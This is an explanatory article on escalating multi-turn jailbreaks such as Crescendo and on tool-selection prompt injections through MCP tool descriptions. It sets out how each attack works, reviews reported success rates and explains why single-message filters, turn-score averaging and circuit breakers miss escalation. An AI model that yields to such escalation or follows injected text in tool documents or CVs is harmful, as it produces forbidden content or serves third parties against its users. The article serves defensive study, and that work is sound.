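# Escalating jailbreak conversations and tool-selection injections, and why single-message filters miss them

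## Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the filters meant to stop them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The companies that offer these models train them to decline certain requests, such as those for working instructions for a weapon, and usually add further checks around them. A jailbreak is an input or conversation by which a user gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. A prompt injection is text from a third party, placed in material a model reads, that changes what the model does for its user.

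In a jailbreak, the user attacks the rules set by whoever runs the model. In a prompt injection, the user has usually done nothing wrong and is often the victim. David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. If the model follows the instruction, the recruiter ends up with a bad shortlist, even though the candidate never had direct access to the recruiter's system.

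Writers don't always distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. Microsoft (2024) treats injection by third parties as one of two families of jailbreak, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), recognises a "direct" prompt injection in which the user is the attacker. Both organisations still sort attacks by who wrote the hostile text. This is the useful way to sort them, because the author determines where the text enters the system and whom a defence has to protect.

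In a feature article, Microsoft ranks indirect attacks as worse than jailbreaks because they can give outsiders access to privileged information. That seems fair as a generalisation, but it won't hold in every case. The company's 2024 guidance has a better rule, which is to judge a jailbreak's severity only by its consequences. A jailbreak that puts harmful text on one user's screen is a limited incident, but the same technique is more serious when used against a system that takes automated actions.

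### What a model reads before it answers

A chat model starts afresh at each reply, even though the conversation feels continuous to the user. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, tells them to send the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent. Both companies can now store the conversation on their own servers (Anthropic's version is in beta), which saves developers some work. The model still has to process the earlier turns for each reply, and OpenAI bills them as input again each time.

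A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. When the user sends a third message, the model reads all three user messages and its own two earlier replies, so those replies influence its next one. Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak, depends on this: it starts harmlessly and escalates by building on the model's replies.

An agent is a language model that acts by calling external tools, which might search a mailbox, query a database or run code. For each tool, the agent also reads a tool document, which contains the name, description and parameters provided by the developer. In tool selection, the agent decides which available tool to call. According to *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the agent bases that decision mainly on the name and description. A tool-selection injection exploits this with a tool document written to make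 an agent choose that tool over others.

Many tool documents now come from third parties through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets outside servers offer tools, with their descriptions, to an agent. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and gave it to an industry consortium under the Linux Foundation about a year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements* (2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software development kits more than 400 million times a month.

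Under the Model Context Protocol specification, a model can discover and call tools on its own, and a server may change its list of tools over time. Shi and colleagues point to research on attacks in which a malicious server changes a tool's description after the agent has approved it. The description the agent reads may therefore differ from the one someone reviewed at installation.

All of this material reaches the model as one stream. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of these applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent that attack by passing the form's contents to the database in a way that it can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next token (a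 word or fragment of a word). He thinks it is quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

### The attack that filters were built for

The most familiar jailbreaks fit into a single message. For example, a user tells the model to play a character who has no restrictions and never declines anything, then makes the forbidden request. NIST classifies this as role-play and lists several related techniques: telling the model not to refuse, dictating an agreeable opening for its reply, or disguising the request in a cipher or a less common language. Other attackers use search software to find strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader but make the model more likely to comply.

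Such a message contains many signs that a filter can detect. Popular personas have recurring names, and ordinary users seldom announce that the rules no longer apply. The forbidden subject appears in the same few lines as the pressure to discuss it, and a machine-generated string does not look like language. Developers have also trained their models against these tricks, and Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, judge that single-turn attacks have generally become less effective as a result.

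Three kinds of check do most of the filtering:

- Keyword matching compares a text with a list of words, phrases or patterns and flags any match.
- A perplexity check uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and flags text above some threshold.
- A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score text as harmful or harmless.

The perplexity of a text of N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i after reading the tokens before it. Predictable prose scores low and gibberish scores high, which is why perplexity checks commonly block the meaningless strings, as Purpura and colleagues report. For the same reason, the checks do little to stop an attacker who writes decent English.

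Keyword lists are easy to extend and trim, but they don't capture meaning and they miss anything their writers did not think of. David C is wary of the whole approach because an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endlessly many ways. Classifiers do better. Communications of the ACM describes a set, trained by Anthropic, that lets Claude answer questions about mustard but not about mustard gas. A keyword list could also separate that pair, but the hope is that a classifier can handle pairs nobody listed. However, Purpura and colleagues find that text classifiers often need training data for a specific kind of harm and struggle with new harms when that data lacks variety. NIST adds that a detector built from a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. Mrinank Sharma, who leads Anthropic's safeguards research, claimed only that such a defence raises the effort an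 attacker needs.

Whether a check judges messages separately or together matters as much as how it scores them. A single-message filter scores each message or document alone, using keywords, patterns, statistics or a trained classifier. A conversation-level detector bases its verdict on several turns together. Running a single-message filter on a longer text does not necessarily make it a conversation-level detector. For example, a keyword list flags a whole transcript exactly when it would flag at least one message in it.

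### Where a defence can sit

Developers can defend a model during training, at the input and at the output. During training, they reward refusals of harmful requests and can also teach the model to rank its instructions above anything in a document that merely looks like an instruction. At the input, where the checks above usually run, they can also wrap outside text in markers that label it as data. At the output, a second model can inspect the reply before the user receives it. An output check has an advantage over an input check because it only needs to recognise the forbidden result, not the attack.

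Agents add two more places to defend. One is the tool list, where the client (the application that connects an agent to servers) decides which tools the agent may know about. MCP lets a tool's author attach labels, for instance that the tool only reads data. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), warns that a stranger can label a tool as read-only and have it delete files. Clients must therefore treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. Tool-selection injections face little resistance here because, according to the same post, most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinctions.

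The other is the action itself. David C would put most of the effort here, into ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads email from strangers would then have no access to tools that a stranger should not use. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. But according to the blog post, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and rely instead on sandboxes (closed environments that contain the damage).

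Microsoft advises using several of these layers together because it assumes any model may be jailbroken. Logging is useful alongside them because an attacker will probably need a few tries, and failed tool calls in the log can reveal the attack early.

### Counting successes, misses and false alarms

Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of tasks, on which an attack achieves its goal. A rate means little until one knows which share it is and how the testers judged success. Suppose a tester tries each of 20 forbidden requests ten times and succeeds in 24 of the 200 attempts. The rate by attempt is 12%, but if those 24 successes are spread over 15 of the 20 requests, the rate by task is 75%. Purpura and colleagues describe testers judging success with keyword lists, classifiers and other language models, each of which makes its own mistakes.

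A defence's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Both matter because a defence can do well on one and badly on the other. Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity check that scores a document one stretch of text at a time. It flagged fewer than 1% of benign tool documents but missed 85.71% of the malicious documents in one set.

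When attacks are rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. If a detector with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% screens 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 attacks, it catches 80 of the attacks but also flags 100 harmless conversations. Flagged or reported cases therefore need triage, which means sorting them by whether they are real, how serious they are and who must act.

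A trust boundary is a point where text or control passes from a party with less authority to a component with more. The CV crosses one when the recruiter's model reads it, because the model can influence the shortlist and the candidate can't. David C likens the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a privileged component that an outsider has tricked into using its privileges for them. A tool document also crosses a trust boundary when an agent reads it, because the agent may be able to read the user's email, which the document's author can't.

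How much that crossing matters depends on the agent's other capabilities. Model Context Protocol, following Willison, lists three that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated the chain with a malicious calendar entry, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Inspecting the tool document for an email search tool therefore can't show whether the tool is safe, because that depends on what else the agent can do.

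Most filters are suited to jailbreaks contained in a single message. An escalating conversation also comes from the user and has the same aim, but it looks different. A tool-selection injection has almost nothing in common with a single-message jailbreak.

| | One-message jailbreak | Escalating conversation | Tool-selection injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The user | The user | A third party who publishes a tool |
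| Channel | A single chat message | Several turns, including the model's own replies | A tool document, chiefly its name and description |
| Visible warning signs | An unrestricted persona, orders not to refuse, an open forbidden request, ciphers or gibberish | Often none in any one message; the sign is the direction of the whole | Often few; the text can pass for an ordinary product description |
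| Possible harm | Forbidden content reaches the user; worse if the system can act on it | The same | The agent runs the attacker's tool, which may expose the user's data or take actions the user never authorised |

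## How an escalating conversation gets past a refusal

Three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), introduced Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. In this jailbreak, the user leads a model to a forbidden answer without openly asking for it. The researchers describe a jailbreak as an attempt to narrow the gap between what a model can do and what it is willing to do. A one-message jailbreak attempts this all at once, whereas in Crescendo the user takes small steps, in ordinary English.

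### The shape of the conversation

The user opens with a general question near the forbidden subject, one that a student might ask. The model's answer contains material that the user never had to write. The user then refers to part of that answer and asks for more, or for the same material in a different form. These follow-ups can be very short because the model rereads the whole conversation at each turn, and the last one may ask only for a change of tone.

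*Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a shorter account for a general technical audience, illustrates this with the example of a blog post claiming that climate change is a hoax. A model would probably refuse to write one if asked directly. So the user first asks what sceptics usually argue, which is a reasonable question, and then has the model rework its answer in stages into a persuasive post, without asking for misinformation in any single message.

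The model therefore writes most of the incriminating text in such a conversation. Other attacks of the period also relied on context, but the attacker had to supply it, for instance by pasting in dozens of invented examples of a model complying. That puts hostile text in the user's messages, which an input filter checks.

Crescendo also works without access to the model's internals or heavy computation, but it needs a system that keeps the conversation history. Russinovich and colleagues note that a system without that history may resist the attack better, but that chat products need it.

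### A small experiment with a swear word

To see what the earlier turns contribute, the researchers chose a mild target, getting a model to write a paragraph containing a common swear word. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 70b because its public weights let them read the probability of each possible next word.

The user asked for a short history of English profanity, then for a short history of the word in question, and finally for a paragraph using "it". The researchers tested the full sequence and versions with parts removed. They also tested a version in which the final request used the word's usual euphemism instead of "it".

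The researchers inferred compliance from the probability that LLaMA-2's reply would begin with "Sure", rather than by grading finished paragraphs. They used this measure because LLaMA-2 tended to begin compliant replies with "Sure" and refusals with "I", as in "I cannot".

| Already in the conversation | Next request | Inferred chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | History of the word | 36.2% |
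| History of profanity | History of the word | 99.99% |
| History of the word | Paragraph using "it" | 17.3% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using "it" | 99.9% |
| Both histories | Paragraph using the word, identified by its euphemism | Under 1% |

Removing the opening turn, the general history of profanity, lowers the chance of compliance from 99.9% to 17.3%. This is surprising because the history of the word already makes clear what "it" means in the final request. The opening turn must therefore raise compliance in some way other than clarifying the request.

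In the last row of the table, both histories are in place, as in the row above, but compliance drops sharply when the user says which word to use. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the model generates enough related content to override its safety training. That can't be quite right as it stands, because the same content did not override that training when the request was explicit. In this experiment, the attack needed both the earlier turns and a final request that contained very little to refuse.

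In a further test, the researchers took the model's reply just before the final request and put it back into the conversation one sentence at a time. The probability of "Sure" generally rose as they added sentences. The fourth sentence had the most influence, but the probability still climbed to 100% when they deleted it, and deleting other influential sentences gave similar results. The effect therefore seems to come from the accumulated text rather than any single sentence. However, a sentence in which the model remarked that the word was controversial interrupted the rise. A model's own caveats may therefore offer some protection later in a conversation, although one example is weak evidence for that.

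The experiment is narrow, covering one model and one swear word. The first-word measure is also only a proxy, because a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a tame paragraph. The 99.99% figure is the model's probability for a single word, not the share of conversations that ended in a breach.

### The foot-in-the-door comparison

Russinovich and colleagues compare Crescendo to the "foot-in-the-door" technique in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. In *Foot-In-The-Door*, Weng, Jin and colleagues (2025) recount a 1966 study in which people who had first displayed a small sign in favour of safe driving were much more willing to put up a large, obtrusive one. A separate paper with a similar title, *Foot In The Door* (2024), made the comparison before Crescendo appeared. It explains jailbreaks through cognitive consistency,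 the idea that people try to keep their actions in line with one another.

Some controlled evidence suggests that models show a similar pattern. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user. The model complied 19% of the time when asked directly, and 100% of the time after it had first delivered a milder insult. They called the study preliminary and followed it with a larger one.

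The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with requests for help in making regulated substances. Across 18,000 conversations, average compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the researchers first got the model to answer an easier, related request. They had picked substances on which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the rate could rise or fall. A language model graded the replies, and its ratings had a correlation of about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The researchers warn that the size of the effect depends on how they worded each technique.

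The comparison has another weakness. In the example that Meincke and colleagues publish, the control conversation contains only the request, while the other also contains an earlier act of compliance and a full answer on a closely related subject. Comparing the two can't show whether the earlier compliance mattered or just the presence of relevant text.

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. Their best guess is that models learn from human writing, in which people tend to follow through on what they have begun, and that training on human feedback then rewards cooperative behaviour. A plainer explanation for Crescendo, which the attack's inventors also give, is that models continue patterns and attend to recent text, especially text they generated themselves. This explanation doesn't require anything like a commitment.

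The swear-word experiment fits the psychological analogy only in part. A person who had just written two cheerful essays on profanity would hardly be shocked by the word chosen for the third. The analogy describes the direction of the effect reasonably well, but it doesn't establish a mechanism. Researchers have since examined models' internal representations for more direct evidence.

For a defender, the explanations all mean that how likely a model is to answer depends on the earlier turns. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), who propose a defence in *THRD*, describe the model's safety behaviour as dependent on the path of the conversation. Earlier turns, including the model's replies, can make a harmful answer more likely even when no turn is openly malicious.

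### How often it worked

Russinovich and colleagues first carried out the attack by hand. They tried ten forbidden tasks, ranging from a drug recipe to a blog post about an election, on seven models. With at most four attempts at each, they got the model to produce the content in all but one of the 70 combinations. These trials show that the attack was possible on a wide range of models, but because experts ran them, they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary attempt would succeed.

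The researchers built a tool that automates the conversation and compared it with four other automated jailbreaks on 50 tasks from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The tool's average success rate was 56.2% on GPT-4, compared with 22% to 40% for the other methods, and 82.6% on Gemini Pro, compared with 24% to 42.4%.

These rates are per attempt. An attempt is one whole conversation, and it succeeds if at least one reply accomplishes the task. GPT-4 judged the replies, but its output sometimes described a reply as doing what the task required and then did not label it a success, citing safety rules. The researchers added a second automated judge to catch these contradictions and checked the highest-scoring results themselves.

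The rates by task are much higher. With ten tries at each task, Crescendo succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks on GPT-4 and on all of them on Gemini Pro. But repetition also helps other attacks, and the best of them reached 86% on GPT-4 and 92% on Gemini Pro. Crescendo's advantage is therefore clearer in how often a single attempt works than in how many tasks it eventually succeeds on. The success rate of a single attempt matters more if the system's operator would notice the failed conversations before one succeeded.

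The abstract describes the results in a confusing way. It credits the automated attack with "29-61% higher performance on GPT-4", which most readers would take either as a difference in percentage points or as an increase over the rival's rate. It is neither. The figures come from dividing the gap by Crescendo's own rate:

- Against the strongest rival, (56.2 − 40.0) / 56.2 = 29%.
- Against the weakest, (56.2 − 22.0) / 56.2 = 61%.

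The gap on GPT-4 is 16 to 34 percentage points. Dividing it by the rival's rate, the usual way to calculate a percentage increase, would give 41% to 155%. The abstract's "49-71%" for Gemini Pro was calculated the same way as its GPT-4 figure and corresponds to 40 to 59 points.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven. One rival method, many-shot jailbreaking, fills a long prompt with examples of harmful compliance. Its inventors had released no code, so Russinovich and colleagues rebuilt it with examples from another source. GPT-4's limit on input length meant they used fewer examples than the inventors recommended. They ran another rival, Chain of Attack, at its default settings and did not repeat it ten times. Crescendo's lead is large enough that these choices probably don't explain all of it, but the exact margins are less reliable than the ranking.

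A second test gave a similar result. On 100 tasks drawn at random from HarmBench, another public benchmark, the automated attack succeeded in 63.2% of attempts on GPT-4, compared with 38.9% for many-shot jailbreaking. It succeeded at least once on 91 of the tasks. The researchers then succeeded on the other nine by hand, which suggests that the automated attack often failed because of the tool's limitations rather than GPT-4's defenses.

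### How many turns, and on which tasks

The researchers recorded the shortest successful conversation for each of 15 tasks on five models. It took fewer than five turns in 66 of those 75 cases and between five and ten in another six. In the remaining three, the tool never succeeded.

In 13 of the 75 cases, though, the shortest success took a single turn, so escalation can't explain it. These requests were mostly for misinformation, along with a story about sex and an article about self-harm. The models' resistance to some of these tasks was evidently weak to begin with, and an overall success rate combines such tasks with others where the earlier messages helped get past a refusal.

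The difficulty varied a great deal by task. All the models did badly at refusing political misinformation, while a sexually explicit scene was hard to get from almost any of them. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 performed very similarly despite the difference in size.

Russinovich and colleagues also took the user's messages from conversations that had succeeded on one model and sent them, unaltered, to another. This worked for most tasks, but less well than a conversation tailored to the model, and for some tasks the success rate fell almost to zero. This drop is to be expected if the attack draws on the model's own replies, since a follow-up about "the second point" makes less sense when the second point has changed. Still, many replays succeeded, so an attacker doesn't always need to adapt the messages to the model.

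### What got in its way

The researchers tested two defences on GPT-4 that wrap each user message in a reminder to behave responsibly or to put safety first. The reminders lowered the attack's success rate on some tasks, particularly hard ones such as a recipe for a toxin. They made no significant difference on others, including election misinformation and a violent story. Letting the automated attack run for longer partly restored its success rate.

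Even with a reminder, the model has to recognise that the current request is a problem. That may be why the reminder helped most with subjects that are alarming however they are described. A toxin recipe looks dangerous regardless of how the conversation reached it, but a request to make an essay more persuasive does not.

An output filter had some success in the manual trials. On Google's Gemini service, running Gemini Pro, the drug recipe and a sexual scene triggered a filter after the model had generated them. The researchers repeated the tasks without the filter and confirmed that the model itself had complied.

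Two out of ten tasks is modest coverage, and some of the other eight would be hard for any such filter to catch, because misinformation often reads like ordinary opinion and an attacker can disguise telltale words by swapping letters for symbols. Even so, Russinovich and Salem wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks apart from output filters. But others have proposed defences that track risk across turns, and Microsoft has described its own filters that look beyond the latest message.

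GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 3 and LLaMA-2 have since been replaced, and the success rates measured on them can't precisely predict those on newer models. But *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Crescendo still obtained seriously harmful answers for 56% of 50 HarmBench tasks on gpt-oss:120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, by the paper's own scoring.

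### The wider family

Crescendo is now one of several multi-turn jailbreaks, which differ mainly in how they plan the conversation. ActorAttack, now called ActorBreaker in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024), starts from people or things connected with the forbidden subject, such as a historical figure or a book. Weng and colleagues' Foot-in-the-Door method makes its requests more harmful in small steps and adds an intermediate step when the model refuses. In *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), several cooperating models plan, conduct and check a varied set of conversations.

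Each paper reports that its own method beats the earlier ones. Weng and colleagues, for example, report an average success rate of 94% across seven models on one benchmark. Such figures are hard to compare because the same attack scores very differently in different papers. Ren and colleagues report that Crescendo succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o and 38% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Rahman and colleagues report 46% and 50%. The two papers therefore differ on which model was more vulnerable to Crescendo, although both used HarmBench tasks and had GPT-4o judge the answers.

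ActorAttack's results vary still more. Ren and colleagues report a success rate of 84.5% on GPT-4o, but Weng and colleagues got 53% when they ran it as a baseline on a smaller set of HarmBench tasks. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, and the choice of tasks and the number of tries also affect the success rate, so a reported rate for a multi-turn attack is best read as specific to the test that produced it.

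Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. Ren and colleagues tried both attacks on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering. Crescendo succeeded on 14% of tasks and ActorAttack on 60%, so the model's resistance to one escalating attack evidently did not imply resistance to the other.

Rahman and colleagues found the same problem in a model trained specifically to resist this kind of attack. They further trained a small Llama 3 model on safety conversations generated with ActorAttack. They reported that Crescendo's success rate fell from 60% on the ordinary model to 12% on the trained one, and ActorAttack's fell from 79% to 21.4%. X-Teaming, whose conversations are more varied, still succeeded on 91.8% of tasks against the trained model.

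## Why defences built on single messages miss the escalation

An escalating conversation has to get past any filter that checks the user's messages, and then past the model's own training. The filter can fail because no single message contains anything it looks for. The model can fail even though it processes the whole conversation, possibly because safety training on single exchanges does not carry over to a reply at the end of a long conversation.

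### Adding up the scores of separate turns

An operator who already has a single-message filter might combine its scores over the conversation. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows how to do this in a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a model and inspects every request. Corll wants to avoid calling another language model, which would cost money, add 100 to 500 milliseconds to each request and be open to injection itself, so the proxy has to rely mainly on pattern matching.

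The proxy compares each message from the user or a tool with lists of suspicious phrases, grouped into categories with fixed weights. Phrases that try to give the model a new role have a weight of 0.5, and those that plant instructions for later have 0.4. Claims of someone's permission have 0.3, as do questions that test whether the model will bend its rules. The score of turn i is the total weight of the categories it matches, capped at 1:

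sᵢ = min(1, Σ w_c)

Corll calls the attacks prompt injections, but most of the test cases come from a collection of jailbreak prompts, and they are jailbreaks in the sense used here.

One way to combine the scores is a weighted average that gives later turns more influence:

A = Σ vᵢsᵢ / Σ vᵢ

Here the weights vᵢ rise in equal steps from 1 at the opening turn to 2 at the latest. The flaw is that the average, A, can't exceed M, the highest score of any turn. Every sᵢ is at most M and every weight is positive, so Σ vᵢsᵢ is at most M × Σ vᵢ. Dividing both sides by Σ vᵢ gives A ≤ M. So if no single turn reaches the threshold, the average can't reach it either, however long the conversation.

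Suppose each of four turns tries to give the model a new role and scores 0.5. With weights of 1, 4/3, 5/3 and 2, the weighted average is 3/6, or 0.5. This is below Corll's threshold of 0.7 for blocking a request, so the conversation passes. Forty such turns would also average 0.5 and pass.

The average does reflect persistence, although Corll says it treats this conversation exactly like one with a single suspicious turn among clean ones. One turn at 0.5 among three zeros averages between 0.08 and 0.17, depending on its position, so a lower threshold could separate the two conversations. But averaging also dilutes blatant turns. A turn that scores 1 among three clean ones averages at most 0.33, although the ordinary filter would have flagged it at once. At any given threshold, the average flags only conversations that the ordinary filter would flag anyway.

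The remedy comes from fields such as change-point detection, in which small deviations add up until they set off an alarm. Corll's replacement formula starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (share of turns that match) + 0.15 × (number of categories − 1) + bonuses

The category term is never negative, and the total stays between 0 and 1. A bonus of 0.2 applies when the scores rise strictly over at least the last three turns. A bonus of 0.7 applies when at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are near-copies, which suggests someone is retrying the same request.

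For the four turns at 0.5, the peak is 0.5, all the turns match and there is only one category. The score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.95, well above the threshold. The table compares the two methods on this and three other conversations.

| Scores of the four turns | Categories matched | Weighted average | Corll's formula | Blocked at 0.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | By Corll's formula only |
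| 0, 0.3, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 0.875 | By Corll's formula only |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.3 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | No |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

### What the 90.8% measures

Corll reports that the formula caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%. It also flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.20%. Almost all the harmless conversations were real conversations with ChatGPT. The false alarms came largely from role-play and creative writing, where people tell a model to be someone else.

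The attacks are less realistic. Corll wrote nine by hand and composed the other 579 from sentences in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts, choosing ones that fell into four of the filter's own categories. The test therefore shows that the formula adds up warning signs well when they are present, but it provides little evidence of how often a real attacker would supply them.

Much of the result also depends on whether scores happen to fall just above or just below the threshold. When Corll raised the weight on persistence from 0.375 to 0.4, recall rose from 77.4% to 89.8%. An attack that matches one category of weight 0.3 on every turn scores 0.3 plus the persistence weight, so the change brought its score to exactly 0.7, the threshold. Many similarly built attacks reached it at the same time. Real attacks would vary more, so a small change in the weight would probably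 matter less.

It is also unclear how independent the final test was of the tuning. Corll says the reported figures come from conversations set aside during tuning. Yet the chart of the tuning runs shows the same totals as the final test (588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations) and, at the chosen setting, the same recall and false positive rate.

Of the 54 attacks that got through, 15 came from a group of 100 that opened with harmless turns and then escalated. The harmless opening lowered the share of turns that matched the listed phrases, so starting slowly gives some advantage even to an attacker who uses those phrases.

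### When every turn scores zero

Corll also ran the weighted average and the new formula on two collections that were left out of the main results. One was SafeMTData, a set of multi-turn conversations that Corll describes as Crescendo-style, from Ren and colleagues, who devised ActorAttack. The other was an Anthropic dataset that Corll used to cover social engineering. Both formulas had 0% recall on both collections.

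The last row of the table shows why. If no message matches a pattern, the peak score and the share of matching turns are both zero, there are no categories to count, and the scores don't rise from turn to turn. Only the bonus for near-copies could still apply, because it compares the wording of messages and ignores their scores, and it could trigger a block by itself. But each message in an escalating conversation asks for something new, and Corll excludes messages under 20 tokens from the comparison, which would leave out many of Crescendo's short follow-ups.

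A recall of zero shows only that no conversation reached 0.7, so some turns may still have scored above zero. Corll attributes the result to the attacks' deliberately innocuous language, which contains none of the phrases on the lists. That seems right given how Crescendo works.

A better formula would not help in that case. If an attack and an equally long, harmless conversation about history homework both score zero on every message, any formula that uses only those scores has the same inputs for both, so it must flag both or neither. A multi-turn attack can therefore defeat this kind of filter in two ways. Averaging can hide evidence that the scores contain, as it did with the four turns at 0.5. Or the scores can contain no evidence at all, as in a Crescendo conversation, and then the only fix is to measure something else.

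*Peak + Accumulation* is inconsistent about whether its formula covers Crescendo. It cites Crescendo as a reason for building the formula and says the bonus for rising scores captures Crescendo's pattern. Later it treats such conversations as out of scope because pattern matching can't follow the direction of a topic. Its results support the later statement.

As the title of another paper, *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), suggests, accumulation can amplify signs of an attack but can't create them. The paper's initial test used nine attacks and 40 harmless cases, each a sequence of events. It compared scoring methods by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Scoring by persistence had an AUC 0.031 higher than scoring by the highest single event, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.033 to 0.100, so the two were effectively tied.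 In these attacks, one event already stood out, so persistence added little. Accumulation should help most when several turns look slightly suspicious but none looks bad enough alone.

### Whether a better classifier finds the signal

Corll's proxy uses a pattern list, which is a crude filter, and never applies it to the model's replies, which contain most of the text that would reveal an attack. Scanning the replies for phrases that try to override a model's rules would achieve little, though, because the model has no reason to write them. A useful check on the replies would have to recognise the forbidden content itself.

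Trained classifiers can detect more than fixed phrases, and in one experiment they appeared to work very well. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested two small classifiers on 500 artificial escalations of five turns each. One flagged every conversation, usually by the second turn. The other, which depended more on particular words, flagged most of them only at the last turn. According to the paper, an attacker who stopped one turn earlier would have evaded this second classifier in 71% of the conversations.

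The way the researchers built those conversations explains much of this. They filled in a fixed template, so the same escalating language recurred throughout, and every conversation ended with the original harmful request, word for word. The paper concludes that the template's language was detectable. A person using Crescendo doesn't follow a fixed template and never needs to make the harmful request openly.

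Larger models can struggle with escalation too. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, used GPT-4.1-mini as a classifier and found that its accuracy fell from 95.5% at the first turn to 48.5% at the fourth. Safety tags based on its verdicts still reduced the rate of unsafe replies at the fourth turn from 78.8% to 26.6%. But in an earlier test on single messages, the same classifier had flagged 45% of harmless prompts, a rate that would block a lot of legitimate use.

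Some existing classifiers can't take a whole conversation as input. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) compared scoring turns separately with scoring 2,400 whole conversations. Its classifier accepted at most 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so the researchers had to cut the longer conversations to fit. Other detectors can follow meaning across many turns, but their cost and error rates also need to be considered.

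### Circuit breakers

The model is the next obstacle. It has the replies that Corll's proxy skips, so a lack of information can't be what defeats it.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed a defence that might have been expected to cope with escalation. Their method trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce harmful text, rather than trying to recognise attacks.

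Each layer of a model turns each token into a list of numbers called a representation. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the list has 4,096 numbers. The list defines an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Arrows for texts that the model treats as similar tend to point in similar directions.

Zou and colleagues collected a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones, then trained a modified copy of the model on both. For the harmful texts, they penalised the copy whenever its arrow r′ still pointed the same way as the original model's arrow r:

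harmful-text penalty = max(0, cos(r, r′))

The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training pushes the copy's arrow away until it has no component in the old direction. For the ordinary texts, the penalty was the distance between the two arrows, ‖r − r′‖, which preserves the copy's normal behaviour. Training began with all the weight on the penalty for harmful texts and ended with equal weight on both.

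A model modified in this way may still refuse as usual. If it doesn't, its reply tends to become incoherent. When asked directly for a blog post promoting self-harm, one such model produced a few broken phrases and then a long run of repeated symbols.

Zou and colleagues argued that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack elicited it, so disrupting that representation should work even against attacks nobody has thought of. In their tests on Llama 3, the average success rate across nine kinds of attack and a set of plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), an outside re-examination, warned that these tests may have overestimated the defence. Zou and colleagues noted that they had focused on single-turn conversations.

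### Crescendo against the protected model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), a Microsoft team that included two of Crescendo's inventors, tested that restriction in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They chose ten forbidden tasks that both the ordinary Llama 3 model and the circuit-breaker version refused when asked directly. They then ran automated Crescendo conversations of up to ten turns, in which the attacking program could withdraw a refused message and try again up to ten times.

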